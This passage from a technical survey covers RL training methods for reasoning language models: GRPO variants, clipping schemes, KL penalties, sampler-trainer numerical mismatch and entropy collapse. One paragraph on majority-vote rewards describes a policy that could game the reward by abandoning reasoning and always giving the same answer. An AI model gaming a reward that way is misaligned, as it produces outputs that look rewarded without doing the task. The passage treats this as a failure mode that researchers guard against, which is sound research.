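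Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter, with similar accuracy. Dividing by answer length may therefore cause some of the lengthening that researchers had attributed to deeper reasoning in R1-Zero-style training. This practice predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's objective does not include it.

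Correcting the length bias seems to have little effect on accuracy. Adding per-token averaging raised DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, though it also made training steadier. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same performance trends with and without the length bias.

Trainers usually cut off answers that reach the length limit and give them a bad score, which can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. *DAPO* reports that leaving truncated answers out of the update raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Its full recipe also uses a graded length penalty. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, there is no deduction up to 16,384 tokens, and the deduction then grows steadily to 1 at the limit. A right answer normally scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432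 tokens scores 0.5. This penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, but *TriCLE* (2026), which trained a vision-language model with a 768-token limit, found that it conflicted with the deliberate reasoning that the prompt required.

### Clipping and rare tokens

Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the size of the increase it allows depends on the starting probability. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise by at most a fifth per batch before its gradient vanishes, so a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the upper bound never stops it from approaching certainty. In DAPO's early runs with symmetric bounds, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. The policy's entropy fell quickly, and the answers in some groups became nearly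 identical.

DAPO raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28, so the token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds. If the token reached its limit in each of ten successive batches, its probability would rise to about 0.06 with the old bound and 0.12 with the new one. DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

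The higher bound raised the score from 36% to 38%. The full recipe reached 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe, which used the same Qwen model and twice as many training steps.

MiniMax found the higher bound less effective in its own training, which made 16 rounds of updates on each batch of rollouts. Tokens such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark the point where a model turns back to check its reasoning, were rare in MiniMax's base model. Their ratios tended to jump in the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the later ones. CISPO keeps every token in the update and caps its weight. For each token it maximises

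sg( min(ρ_it, c) ) · A_i · log π(y_it),

where c is the cap and sg, for "stop gradient", means that the trainer treats the weight as a constant. Take a token with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1. With DAPO's bound of 1.28, its gradient is zero. With CISPO and a cap of 1.28, training still raises its log-probability, with a weight of 1.28.

The cap makes the gradient slightly biased. It also limits only the size of each update, so CISPO can keep raising a token's probability even after it has risen a long way. In MiniMax's comparison, which used DAPO's training questions and the same Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps.

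### One ratio for the whole answer

Clipping each token separately can miss a large change in the whole answer's probability, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, GRPO clips none of them, but the answer becomes 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the product can reach 10^50 with every token within bounds. At a ratio of 1.2 per token, the product reaches 10^50 after 632 tokens.

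GSPO computes one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s_i = [ π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ]^(1/|y_i|),

where π_old is the policy that sampled the answer. In the example, s_i is 1.01. Without the root, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and answers of different lengths would need different bounds. Averages over many tokens move little, so the bounds are tight. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004. An answer at 1.01 is far outside this range, and if its advantage is positive, GSPO drops the whole answer from the update.

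Zheng and colleagues proposed GSPO because they object to how GRPO uses importance ratios. These ratios reweight samples from an old policy to correct for its difference from the current one, but the correction works only on average, over many samples. GRPO has a single sample at each token position, so they argue that its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long answers. They also argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer, because the reward does.

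This reasoning supports the plain product better than the geometric mean, because the product is the exact correction for a whole answer and its root is a different quantity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* therefore overstates the case when it calls GSPO "theoretically correct" for reused rollouts. The bound on s_i also lets the probability of a whole answer change more when the answer is longer. With an s_i of 1.0004, a 1,000-token answer becomes 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token answer becomes 55 times as likely.

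GSPO's success is probably due more to its clipping than to its weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two GSPO-style runs that both clipped whole answers, only one of which also weighted them by s_i. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. With bounds as tight as those of Zheng and colleagues, most unclipped answers have a weight of almost exactly 1, so similar curves are expected and GSPO works mainly by leaving out the clipped answers.

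In training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO's clipping excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO's, yet GSPO reached higher rewards and benchmark scores with the same amount of computation. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts the model chose for the same text were different, and individual token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the software recorded the original choice of experts and reused it. GSPO did not need this because it uses the probability of the whole answer, which fluctuates less.

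GSPO keeps GRPO's division by answer length, so it still penalises each token in a long wrong answer less than each token in a short one. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that using a single ratio for the whole answer hides differences between tokens and that tight clipping bounds can slow learning. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and GSPO and GRPO hardly differ.

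Later evidence for sequence-level ratios is mixed. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which sets a separate clipping bound for each prompt, scored 17.9% on AIME 2024 with sequence-level ratios and 14.6% with token-level ones. But the averages across all its mathematics benchmarks were close, at 37.9% and 37.6%. Agent developers still choose GSPO. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training on a sequence of tasks, and *Glasseek* (2026) bases a search agent's training on it.

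### The KL penalty

At each token, GRPO estimates the distance from the reference model as

D = u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π.

D is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy gives it 0.5 and the reference model 0.1, then u = 0.2 and D = 0.2 + 1.61 − 1 = 0.81. Averaged over the policy's own samples, D equals the KL divergence, and it is less noisy than the plain log-ratio that PPO subtracts from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits drift within an iteration rather than over the whole run.

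According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty mainly guards against errors in a learned reward model, which is accurate only for text resembling its training data. A program that checks a final answer doesn't become less accurate when the policy's style changes. Liu and colleagues therefore drop the penalty, which also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. CISPO has no KL term either, and *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that solve mathematics with tools, omits it to encourage exploration.

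Some developers keep the KL penalty where the reward is less reliable. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the model trains without known solutions, and an answer earns a reward by agreeing with the majority of its group. A policy could earn this reward by abandoning its reasoning and always giving the same answer. A KL penalty on the reasoning tokens discourages that strategy, and the penalty grows with the length of the reasoning. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewards a model for its own certainty, found that a penalty with β = 0.005 only moderately slowed the collapse of training.

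The effect of the KL penalty depends on its strength. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that β = 0.001 preserved the gains of GRPO, while β = 0.1 lowered performance by more than five percentage points. *ARMOR* (2026) found that the penalty did not make training both stable and able to improve, even when the reference was the best model so far. The penalty is large when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, but small when the policy abandons good alternatives. For example, if the reference model uses each of two valid methods half the time and the policy uses only one of them, the KL divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69.

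### How much the choice matters

Most comparisons between variants come from a variant's own inventors and stop after a fairly short run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested many of the choices together, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems, and measured the model's success rate on these every 100 steps. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

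R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the initial success rate and R_max is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. The fit distinguishes methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues first changed one choice at a time in a GRPO-like baseline with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in ScaleRL and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting the curve to the first 8,000 and using it to predict the rest.

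The predictions matched the later results closely, but they covered only the last, flat part of the curve, which made the test easier. With the fitted values for ScaleRL (C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92), the curve reaches 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. The same is true of the largest run, where a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 100,000. The prediction still required the right kind of curve, since a power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%, although the run was levelling off near 65%.

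| Choice in ScaleRL | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect when removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's clipping | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling; B falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference with the 8-billion-parameter model |
| Equal weight for every token in a group | Highest ceiling of three kinds of averaging | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
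| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | Little difference | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
| Leaving out silent groups | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |

From three repeated runs, Khatri and colleagues estimate the error in a fitted ceiling at about 0.02, and all the second-stage ceilings lie within that margin. Several choices that raised the ceiling of the weak baseline thus affected only the speed of the full recipe, probably because they address overlapping problems. For example, the 32-bit final layer reduces numerical errors in the importance ratios, and DAPO's clipping is more sensitive to these errors than CISPO's. Changing DAPO's upper bound altered the ceiling, whereas CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

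Even with the full recipe, the ceiling rose with scale, from 0.610 to 0.645 with either a larger batch or room for longer answers, and to 0.710 with Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. Unlike DAPO, ScaleRL controls length by interrupting long reasoning with a phrase telling the model to give its final answer. Replacing the interruptions with a length penalty did not improve results. None of the main runs used a KL penalty, so the study provides no evidence on whether to include one.

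GSPO's ceiling in the first stage was close to CISPO's and much higher than that of DAPO's clipping, but several GSPO runs suddenly collapsed. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. Khatri and colleagues found no error in their code that would explain the collapses. These results conflict with Zheng and colleagues' claim that GSPO resolves the instability of mixture-of-experts models, at least if that is meant as a general rule.

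Zhou, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning*, compared 14 methods on a smaller scale. All of them trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for 675 steps, in groups of eight. These are some of the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.0% |
| DAPO | 45.7% |
| CISPO | 46.4% |
| GSPO | 47.5% |
| GRPO | 47.8% |
| PPO | 47.9% |
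| GRPO without the KL penalty | 48.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 48.6% |
| SAPO | 48.9% |

SAPO, the highest scorer, replaces the sharp cut-off of clipping with a weight that decreases gradually as the ratio moves away from 1. Every method gained at least 7.7 points over the starting model, and the best and worst methods differ by only 3.2 points. Because each method has only one score, differences of half a point, such as the one between GRPO with and without the KL penalty, may be noise.

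Zhou's comparison and ScaleRL differ in how often they reuse rollouts, which may explain why CISPO's place below plain GRPO in Zhou's results seems to contradict ScaleRL. Zhou sampled answers to 128 prompts at a time and split them into two updates. In the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping can act only in the second. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, and ScaleRL trained on rollouts up to eight updates old. Methods that change clipping therefore had little opportunity to help in Zhou's runs, which are better evidence about short training on fresh samples than about the long runs MiniMax designed CISPO for.

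## When the model that samples differs from the model that learns

In the first update after sampling, every token's importance ratio should be exactly 1, but it rarely is, because the software that writes the rollouts (the sampler) and the software that computes the gradients (the trainer) give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. This training-inference mismatch can make a run collapse after hundreds of steps of steady improvement. Many developers also deliberately train on rollouts from older weights to keep their machines busy, which adds a second difference between the sampler and the trainer.

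### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

The sampler generates one token at a time for a changing set of prompts, while the trainer processes whole answers at once. Developers therefore use separate programs for the two jobs, commonly vLLM for sampling and Megatron-Core for training. The two programs divide the work among chips differently.

As a result, the two programs add up the same numbers in different orders, and at low precision the order affects the total. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The next bfloat16 number above 2 is 2.015625. If a chip adds 0.0078125 to 2, the exact result lies halfway between these two numbers and rounds back to 2. Adding 0.0078125 a second time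 gives 2 again. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.015625, and the total is 2.015625.

Mixture-of-experts models magnify such differences. When two experts score almost equally for a token, a rounding error can send the token through a different expert. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model on which Alibaba tested GSPO. Changing one number in the first layer, for one token, by a single rounding unit changed the log-probabilities of later tokens by 69% to 91% of the usual difference between sampler and trainer. Two runs of the same program with the same settings differed by 95% to 97% of that difference, so making the sampler and trainer nearly identical achieves very little.

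The mismatch is also large compared with the policy change that the importance ratio is supposed to measure. Among tokens of equal entropy, the median mismatch was 65% to 96% of the median change in log-probability from one update.

### Policy lag

In synchronous training, sampling and updating alternate. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) notes that one batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the training chips sit idle. Asynchronous training runs both jobs at once on separate chips. According to the survey *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, nearly all developers of leading open-weight models now work this way and report two to three times the throughput.

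The drawback is policy lag, the number of weight updates between sampling a rollout and training on it. If the sampler generates an answer with version 100 of the weights and the trainer uses it at version 108, the lag is 8. Some systems load new weights during a rollout, so parts of the same answer come from different versions. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories*, argue that importance ratios remain valid for such rollouts if each rollout is treated as having its own sampling policy.

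A longer lag gives the policy more time to change, which spreads out the ratios. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that highly asynchronous training produces some very large ratios, so a small fraction of the samples dominates each update. *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, a guide to the open-source training library OpenRLHF, recommends starting with a lag of about one update and raising it only if training has to wait for rollouts.

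### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such small differences can ruin a run. At a given point in an answer, let p_v be the trainer's probability for token v and q_v the sampler's. The token's score is s_v = ∇log p_v, the direction that makes it more likely. Since the sampler chooses the token, the average update is

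E_q[ R · s ] = E_q[R] · s̄ + Cov_q(R, s), where s̄ = Σ q_v · s_v

and R is the reward or advantage. The covariance is the signal, because it depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The first term is the drift. It depends on the rewards only through their average, so it contains no information about which token was better. When q equals p, s̄ is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the drift disappears.

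Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The trainer gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the sampler (0.6, 0.4), and the reward is always 1. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. For the first logit, the derivative of log p is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the sampler picks the first token and −0.5 if it picks the second. The expected update is therefore

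0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1.

Both tokens earn the same reward, so there is nothing to learn, yet training makes the first token more likely. The whole update is drift that moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's.

If the sampler never changed, the trainer would stop at (0.6, 0.4). But in RL the sampler receives the trainer's new weights after each update, and its own error shifts the probabilities again. Suppose the error always raises the first token's log-odds by 0.405, the amount that turns 0.5 into 0.6. After one update with a step size of 1, the trainer's probability for the first token is 0.55 and the sampler's is 0.65. After ten updates the trainer's probability is 0.83, and it keeps rising towards 1.

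This feedback would explain why supervised fine-tuning works well on text from an entirely different model while RL can fail because of rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They added fixed noise to the sampler's copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable when the sampler never received new weights, but was the least stable of the three reward schemes tested when it did.

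Subtracting the group mean reduces the drift, and removes it completely in the two-token example because every advantage is zero. When rewards vary, the advantages average to zero over all answers to a prompt, but not necessarily among answers that share the same opening steps. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time, but 90% of the time after a good first step. The expected advantage after that step is +0.4, and the mismatch from the example would add a drift of 0.04. After a mistake that cuts the chance of success to 10%, the drift would be −0.04. Positive drift moves the trainer towards the sampler and negative drift moves it away, even if the choice between the two tokens doesn't affect the answer. In the Countdown test, group-centred rewards were the most stable choice for a sampler that kept receiving new weights.

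Zhu and colleagues observed a collapse at normal precision and without policy lag. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on DAPO's mathematics questions, with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. With the same recipe and no mismatch, accuracy reached 36.7% and the reward was still rising. They ran each version only once, but the two runs were almost indistinguishable over the first 120 steps, and in the failing run the mismatch grew before the reward fell. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found that small numerical differences alone can cause a collapse.

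### Reweighting tokens and centring scores

Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by p/q. In the two-token example the weights are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the expected update becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The correction is exact on average but can be very noisy. If the sampler's probabilities were (0.95, 0.05), the second token would appear in only one sample in twenty, with a weight of 10.

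Practical methods therefore limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling caps them, usually at 2, much as CISPO does. Masked importance sampling drops every token whose weight lies outside a set range. IcePop, a masked method from the developers of the Ling models, keeps only tokens with weights between 0.5 and 5. Limiting the weights reduces noise but brings back part of the drift.

Score centring, Marek and Ryabinin's own method, subtracts the drift by replacing each score s with s − s̄. In the example s̄ is 0.1, so the two scores become 0.4 and −0.6, and their average under the sampler is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The correction is the same whichever token the sampler picks, so it adds no noise. When the sampler's probabilities are (0.95, 0.05), the variance of a single sample's contribution is 0.05 with score centring and 1.32 with exact importance sampling.

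| Method | Drift with the sampler at (0.6, 0.4) | Drift with the sampler at (0.95, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Exact importance sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Masked outside 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score centring | 0 | 0 |

Score centring has a different bias because it measures the signal under the sampler's probabilities. If the first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the trainer's true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Score centring gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first sampler, but only 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second. Marek and Ryabinin therefore recommend combining score centring with truncated or masked importance sampling when the trainer can move far from the sampler. In a test where the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, these combinations did best. The clipping rules of PPO and DAPO also worked despite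 this lag, but they failed when the mismatch came from quantisation, which means storing numbers in fewer bits.

Exact score centring needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these for a batch of 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled to the right total. This worked as well as the exact form, and training time stayed within 1% of the other methods'.

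In Zhu and colleagues' system, truncated importance sampling required an extra pass through the trainer, which made each step 15% to 21% longer, and it delayed the collapse of their run by only 20 steps. This short delay is hard to explain by drift at individual tokens alone, since few ratios would have come near the cap of 2 while the mismatch was still small.

A likely reason is that weighting tokens one by one does not correct for the text before them. The sampler more often picks tokens it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, so the differences tend to have the same sign and add up. In the two-token example, the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token is lower than the sampler's by 0.02 on average. Over 1,000 such tokens, the trainer's probability for the whole answer would typically be about 500 million times lower than the sampler's. Real mismatches are far smaller,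 but Zhu and colleagues measured the same one-sided pattern, and it became much stronger as the collapse began.

### Replaying the sampler's computation

For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay removes one large source of error by making the trainer use the experts that the sampler chose. The gradient may therefore go to experts that the trainer would not have selected, and the other rounding differences remain. Zhu and colleagues combined routing replay with truncation, masking and score centring, starting from step 200 of a run that later collapsed. The combination prevented the collapse and reached 35.8% on AIME 2024, but it left 27% to 56% of the mismatch and made each step 35% to 47% longer. They did not test score centring alone, so its own effect on step time is largely unknown.

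Higher precision reduces the rounding errors themselves. The 16-bit format FP16 keeps three more significant binary digits than bfloat16, which makes its rounding errors about eight times smaller. Marek and Ryabinin say this greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. *Defeating the Trainer Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* cites earlier work in which switching to FP16 eliminated the problem. However, FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so large intermediate values can overflow. ScaleRL raises precision only in the final layer, using 32 bits to compute the logits.

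In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of replay by replacing the trainer's intermediate results during training with the values that the sampler recorded, while the gradient still passes through the trainer's own operations. They prove that replaying only the logits is mathematically the same as score centring. In the two-token example, with the sampler's probability in place of the trainer's, the derivative for the first logit equals the centred score, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the sampler picks the first token and −0.6 if it picks the second.

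The proof supports a different goal for training. Aghajohari and colleagues aim to raise the sampler's success rate, because users will receive its answers, and they use the trainer to estimate the gradient of that rate. On this view, the small value of 0.05 in the earlier example is correct, because a sampler that already picks the better token 95% of the time has little left to gain.

Replaying every layer's results, not only the logits, improved learning in most of Aghajohari and colleagues' tests. In one, they used a quantised sampler and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After 600 steps, the model trained with full replay solved 55.9% of the validation puzzles, compared with 45.6% for the model trained with score centring. The full version also gave less weight to tokens where the two models' intermediate results differed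 strongly, a rule that the researchers admit has little theory behind it. A batch of 256 long answers can produce 370 gibibytes of recorded values, but training was as fast as with score centring because the data was transferred while the chips were computing.

### The quantisation experiments

Quantisation reduces the resources needed for sampling but increases the mismatch between sampler and trainer. In their largest experiment, Marek and Ryabinin kept the trainer at 16 bits and quantised only the sampler, including its KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems for 800 steps, with 16 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The percentages are the shares of sampled answers that were correct at the end of training.

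| Sampler | No correction | Masked | Truncated | Score centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| With a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | Collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

At the mildest level no correction was necessary, and at the middle level truncation and score centring performed about equally. The case for score centring at this scale therefore depends on the last row, which is based on four runs with score centring, three each with truncation and masking, and one with no correction. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe on purpose because, they argue, drift accumulates, so a short run with a large mismatch can stand in for a long run with a small one.

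Aghajohari and colleagues repeated the most severe setting and consider it somewhat unrealistic. It quantises the cache without the standard techniques for limiting the damage, which cuts the untrained model's accuracy from 37% to 4%. Even the best result in the last row, 30%, is below the original 37%. The limit of 1,024 tokens is also much too short for this model. In their own runs of this setting, full replay with the weighting rule matched score centring but took longer to do so. Adding truncated importance sampling to score centring stopped learning altogether in this setting and slowed it in their quantised 4-billion-parameter runs. The advice to combine the two methods therefore seems to apply to policy lag but not to quantisation.

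Developers have nevertheless begun to use score centring. Lambert gives StableReinforce, part of Thinking Machines' training service Tinker, as an example of industry adoption.

### Making the arithmetic match

Another option is to remove the mismatch instead of correcting for it. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If the sampler's and trainer's kernels add numbers in the same order and round at the same points, the two probabilities agree to the last bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated this in an RL run with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

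Zhang and colleagues at Google did the same across 64 TPU chips. They fixed the order of addition within and between chips, used one routine to turn logits into log-probabilities, and used the sampler's kernels for the trainer's forward pass. To locate errors, they also had the sampling software score each finished answer again, all at once. The fault is within the sampling software if this score differs from the one recorded during generation, and between the sampler and the trainer if it differs from the trainer's score.

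REINFORCE Zero, a method from Nvidia and Inferact, combines matched kernels with asynchronous training. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes of the gap between sampler and trainer. Policy lag changes the probabilities smoothly, and importance sampling can correct for it. Kernel differences fluctuate and persist despite importance sampling. Once the kernels match, REINFORCE Zero uses plain importance weights without clipping or rejecting samples.

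With this method, training remained stable for 20,000 updates with policy lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics, and the model could still learn at a lag of 64 on tasks that involve tools. Throughput was 2.40 times that of synchronous training. The synchronous runs also used matched kernels, so this figure measures the speedup from asynchrony and not how much matching slows training.

### Is removing the mismatch practical?

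Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to remove the mismatch completely. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order take extensive engineering work and use the chips less efficiently. In any asynchronous system, the sampler also lags somewhat behind the learner, so developers need a correction anyway. Aghajohari and colleagues also expect some mismatch to remain, because exact agreement is hard to maintain while engineers keep optimising the sampler for speed.

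Shen and colleagues report that matching the kernels slowed sampling modestly. It reduced throughput by 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On its successor, V4.1-Flash, the sampling step took at most 10% longer than with the fastest kernels. An AI agent now matches the kernels for each new model, which weakens the objection about engineering work. The 20,000 updates are also more direct evidence about long runs than 800 steps with an exaggerated mismatch.

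Zhu and colleagues found much larger slowdowns when they tested five systems that impose a common order of addition, including the vLLM recipe behind the 8.7% figure. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, individual operations ran at 3% to 19% of normal speed in the worst cases. A complete training step with one of the systems, VeXact, took 7 to 11 times as long as usual, mainly because its sampler cannot divide a model among several chips. These worst cases come from a different model and different hardware, so they do not refute the 8.7% figure, but they show that the slowdown depends heavily on the model and the system.

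Zhu and colleagues' own system, Unimatch, has each chip compute complete results where possible, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, it converts the partial results to integers before adding them. Integer sums are the same in any order, so Unimatch doesn't need to impose a common one. The sampler and trainer gave identical values for all 16.6 billion tokens of the 300-step run, whereas the ordinary software gave different values for 88.2% of them. A training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as usual. The trainer's peak memory use was 21% to 34% higher, and each new type of operation requires a new kernel in both programs.

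The objection that matching is too slow had therefore weakened two months after Marek and Ryabinin published their paper in September 2026. It still applies when the sampler runs at lower precision than the trainer to save time. Matching the two would mean either giving up that saving or running the trainer at the same low precision, and Marek and Ryabinin consider a shared quantisation scheme preferable in practice.

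## Loss of variety, and whether training adds new abilities

A run with perfectly matched arithmetic can still stop learning, because GRPO learns only from groups whose answers differ. As the tokens in rewarded answers become more probable, the policy's answers grow more alike and more groups provide no learning signal. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse. It bears on a dispute over whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it choose more reliably among answers it could already produce.

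### Entropy and reward

The entropy of a next-token distribution is H = −Σ p log p. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, 0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics or code without a KL penalty. Over 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 both figures were above 93%. The two quantities followed a simple curve:

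R = −a · e^H + b,

where R is the validation accuracy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at 0.1. It can't exceed b − a, or 50%, which it reaches when entropy runs out.

For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, which differ in how they estimate advantages, all followed the same curve on a 7-billion-parameter model. But Khatri and colleagues later found that changing the clipping could change the maximum performance a run reaches.

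The curve doesn't show that preserving entropy would raise accuracy. Cui and colleagues tried a bonus for high entropy. Small bonuses did almost nothing, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate setting kept entropy steady but did no better than the other runs. A KL penalty against the reference model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. They add that entropy has behaved differently in other models and in training on data from other policies.

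### The covariance that drives the fall

Suppose an update changes the logit of each token v by Δz_v. To first order, the token's probability p_v changes by p_v times the difference between Δz_v and the average change. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p_v, Δz_v ),

with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the policy. If each logit changes in proportion to the token's advantage A, with step size η, then

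ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log p, A ).

This second form comes from the natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts for how strongly each weight affects the probabilities. The ordinary gradient uses p · A instead of A.

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only the common one leads to a right answer. Their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.198, and entropy falls by about 0.198η. If only the rare token leads to a right answer, the signs reverse and entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy therefore falls when the most probable tokens are also the best ones, as they usually are in a competent model.

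The derivation assumes a separate adjustable logit for every token in every context, whereas a language model uses shared weights to compute them all. Cui and colleagues still found that the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves in a GRPO run without clipping. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger for easier prompts. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes further loss of variety to sampling, because updates from a finite batch favour answers that happen to be in it and suppress valid alternatives that are not. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links more severe entropy collapse to a worse match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

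### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A few tokens have an outsized effect. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the average covariance was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that restrain only such tokens. Both begin by computing, for every token in the batch,

(log π − average log π) · (A − average A).

Clip-Cov then randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and sets their gradient to zero. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest scores, taking the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model or the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It keeps these tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that sampled them.

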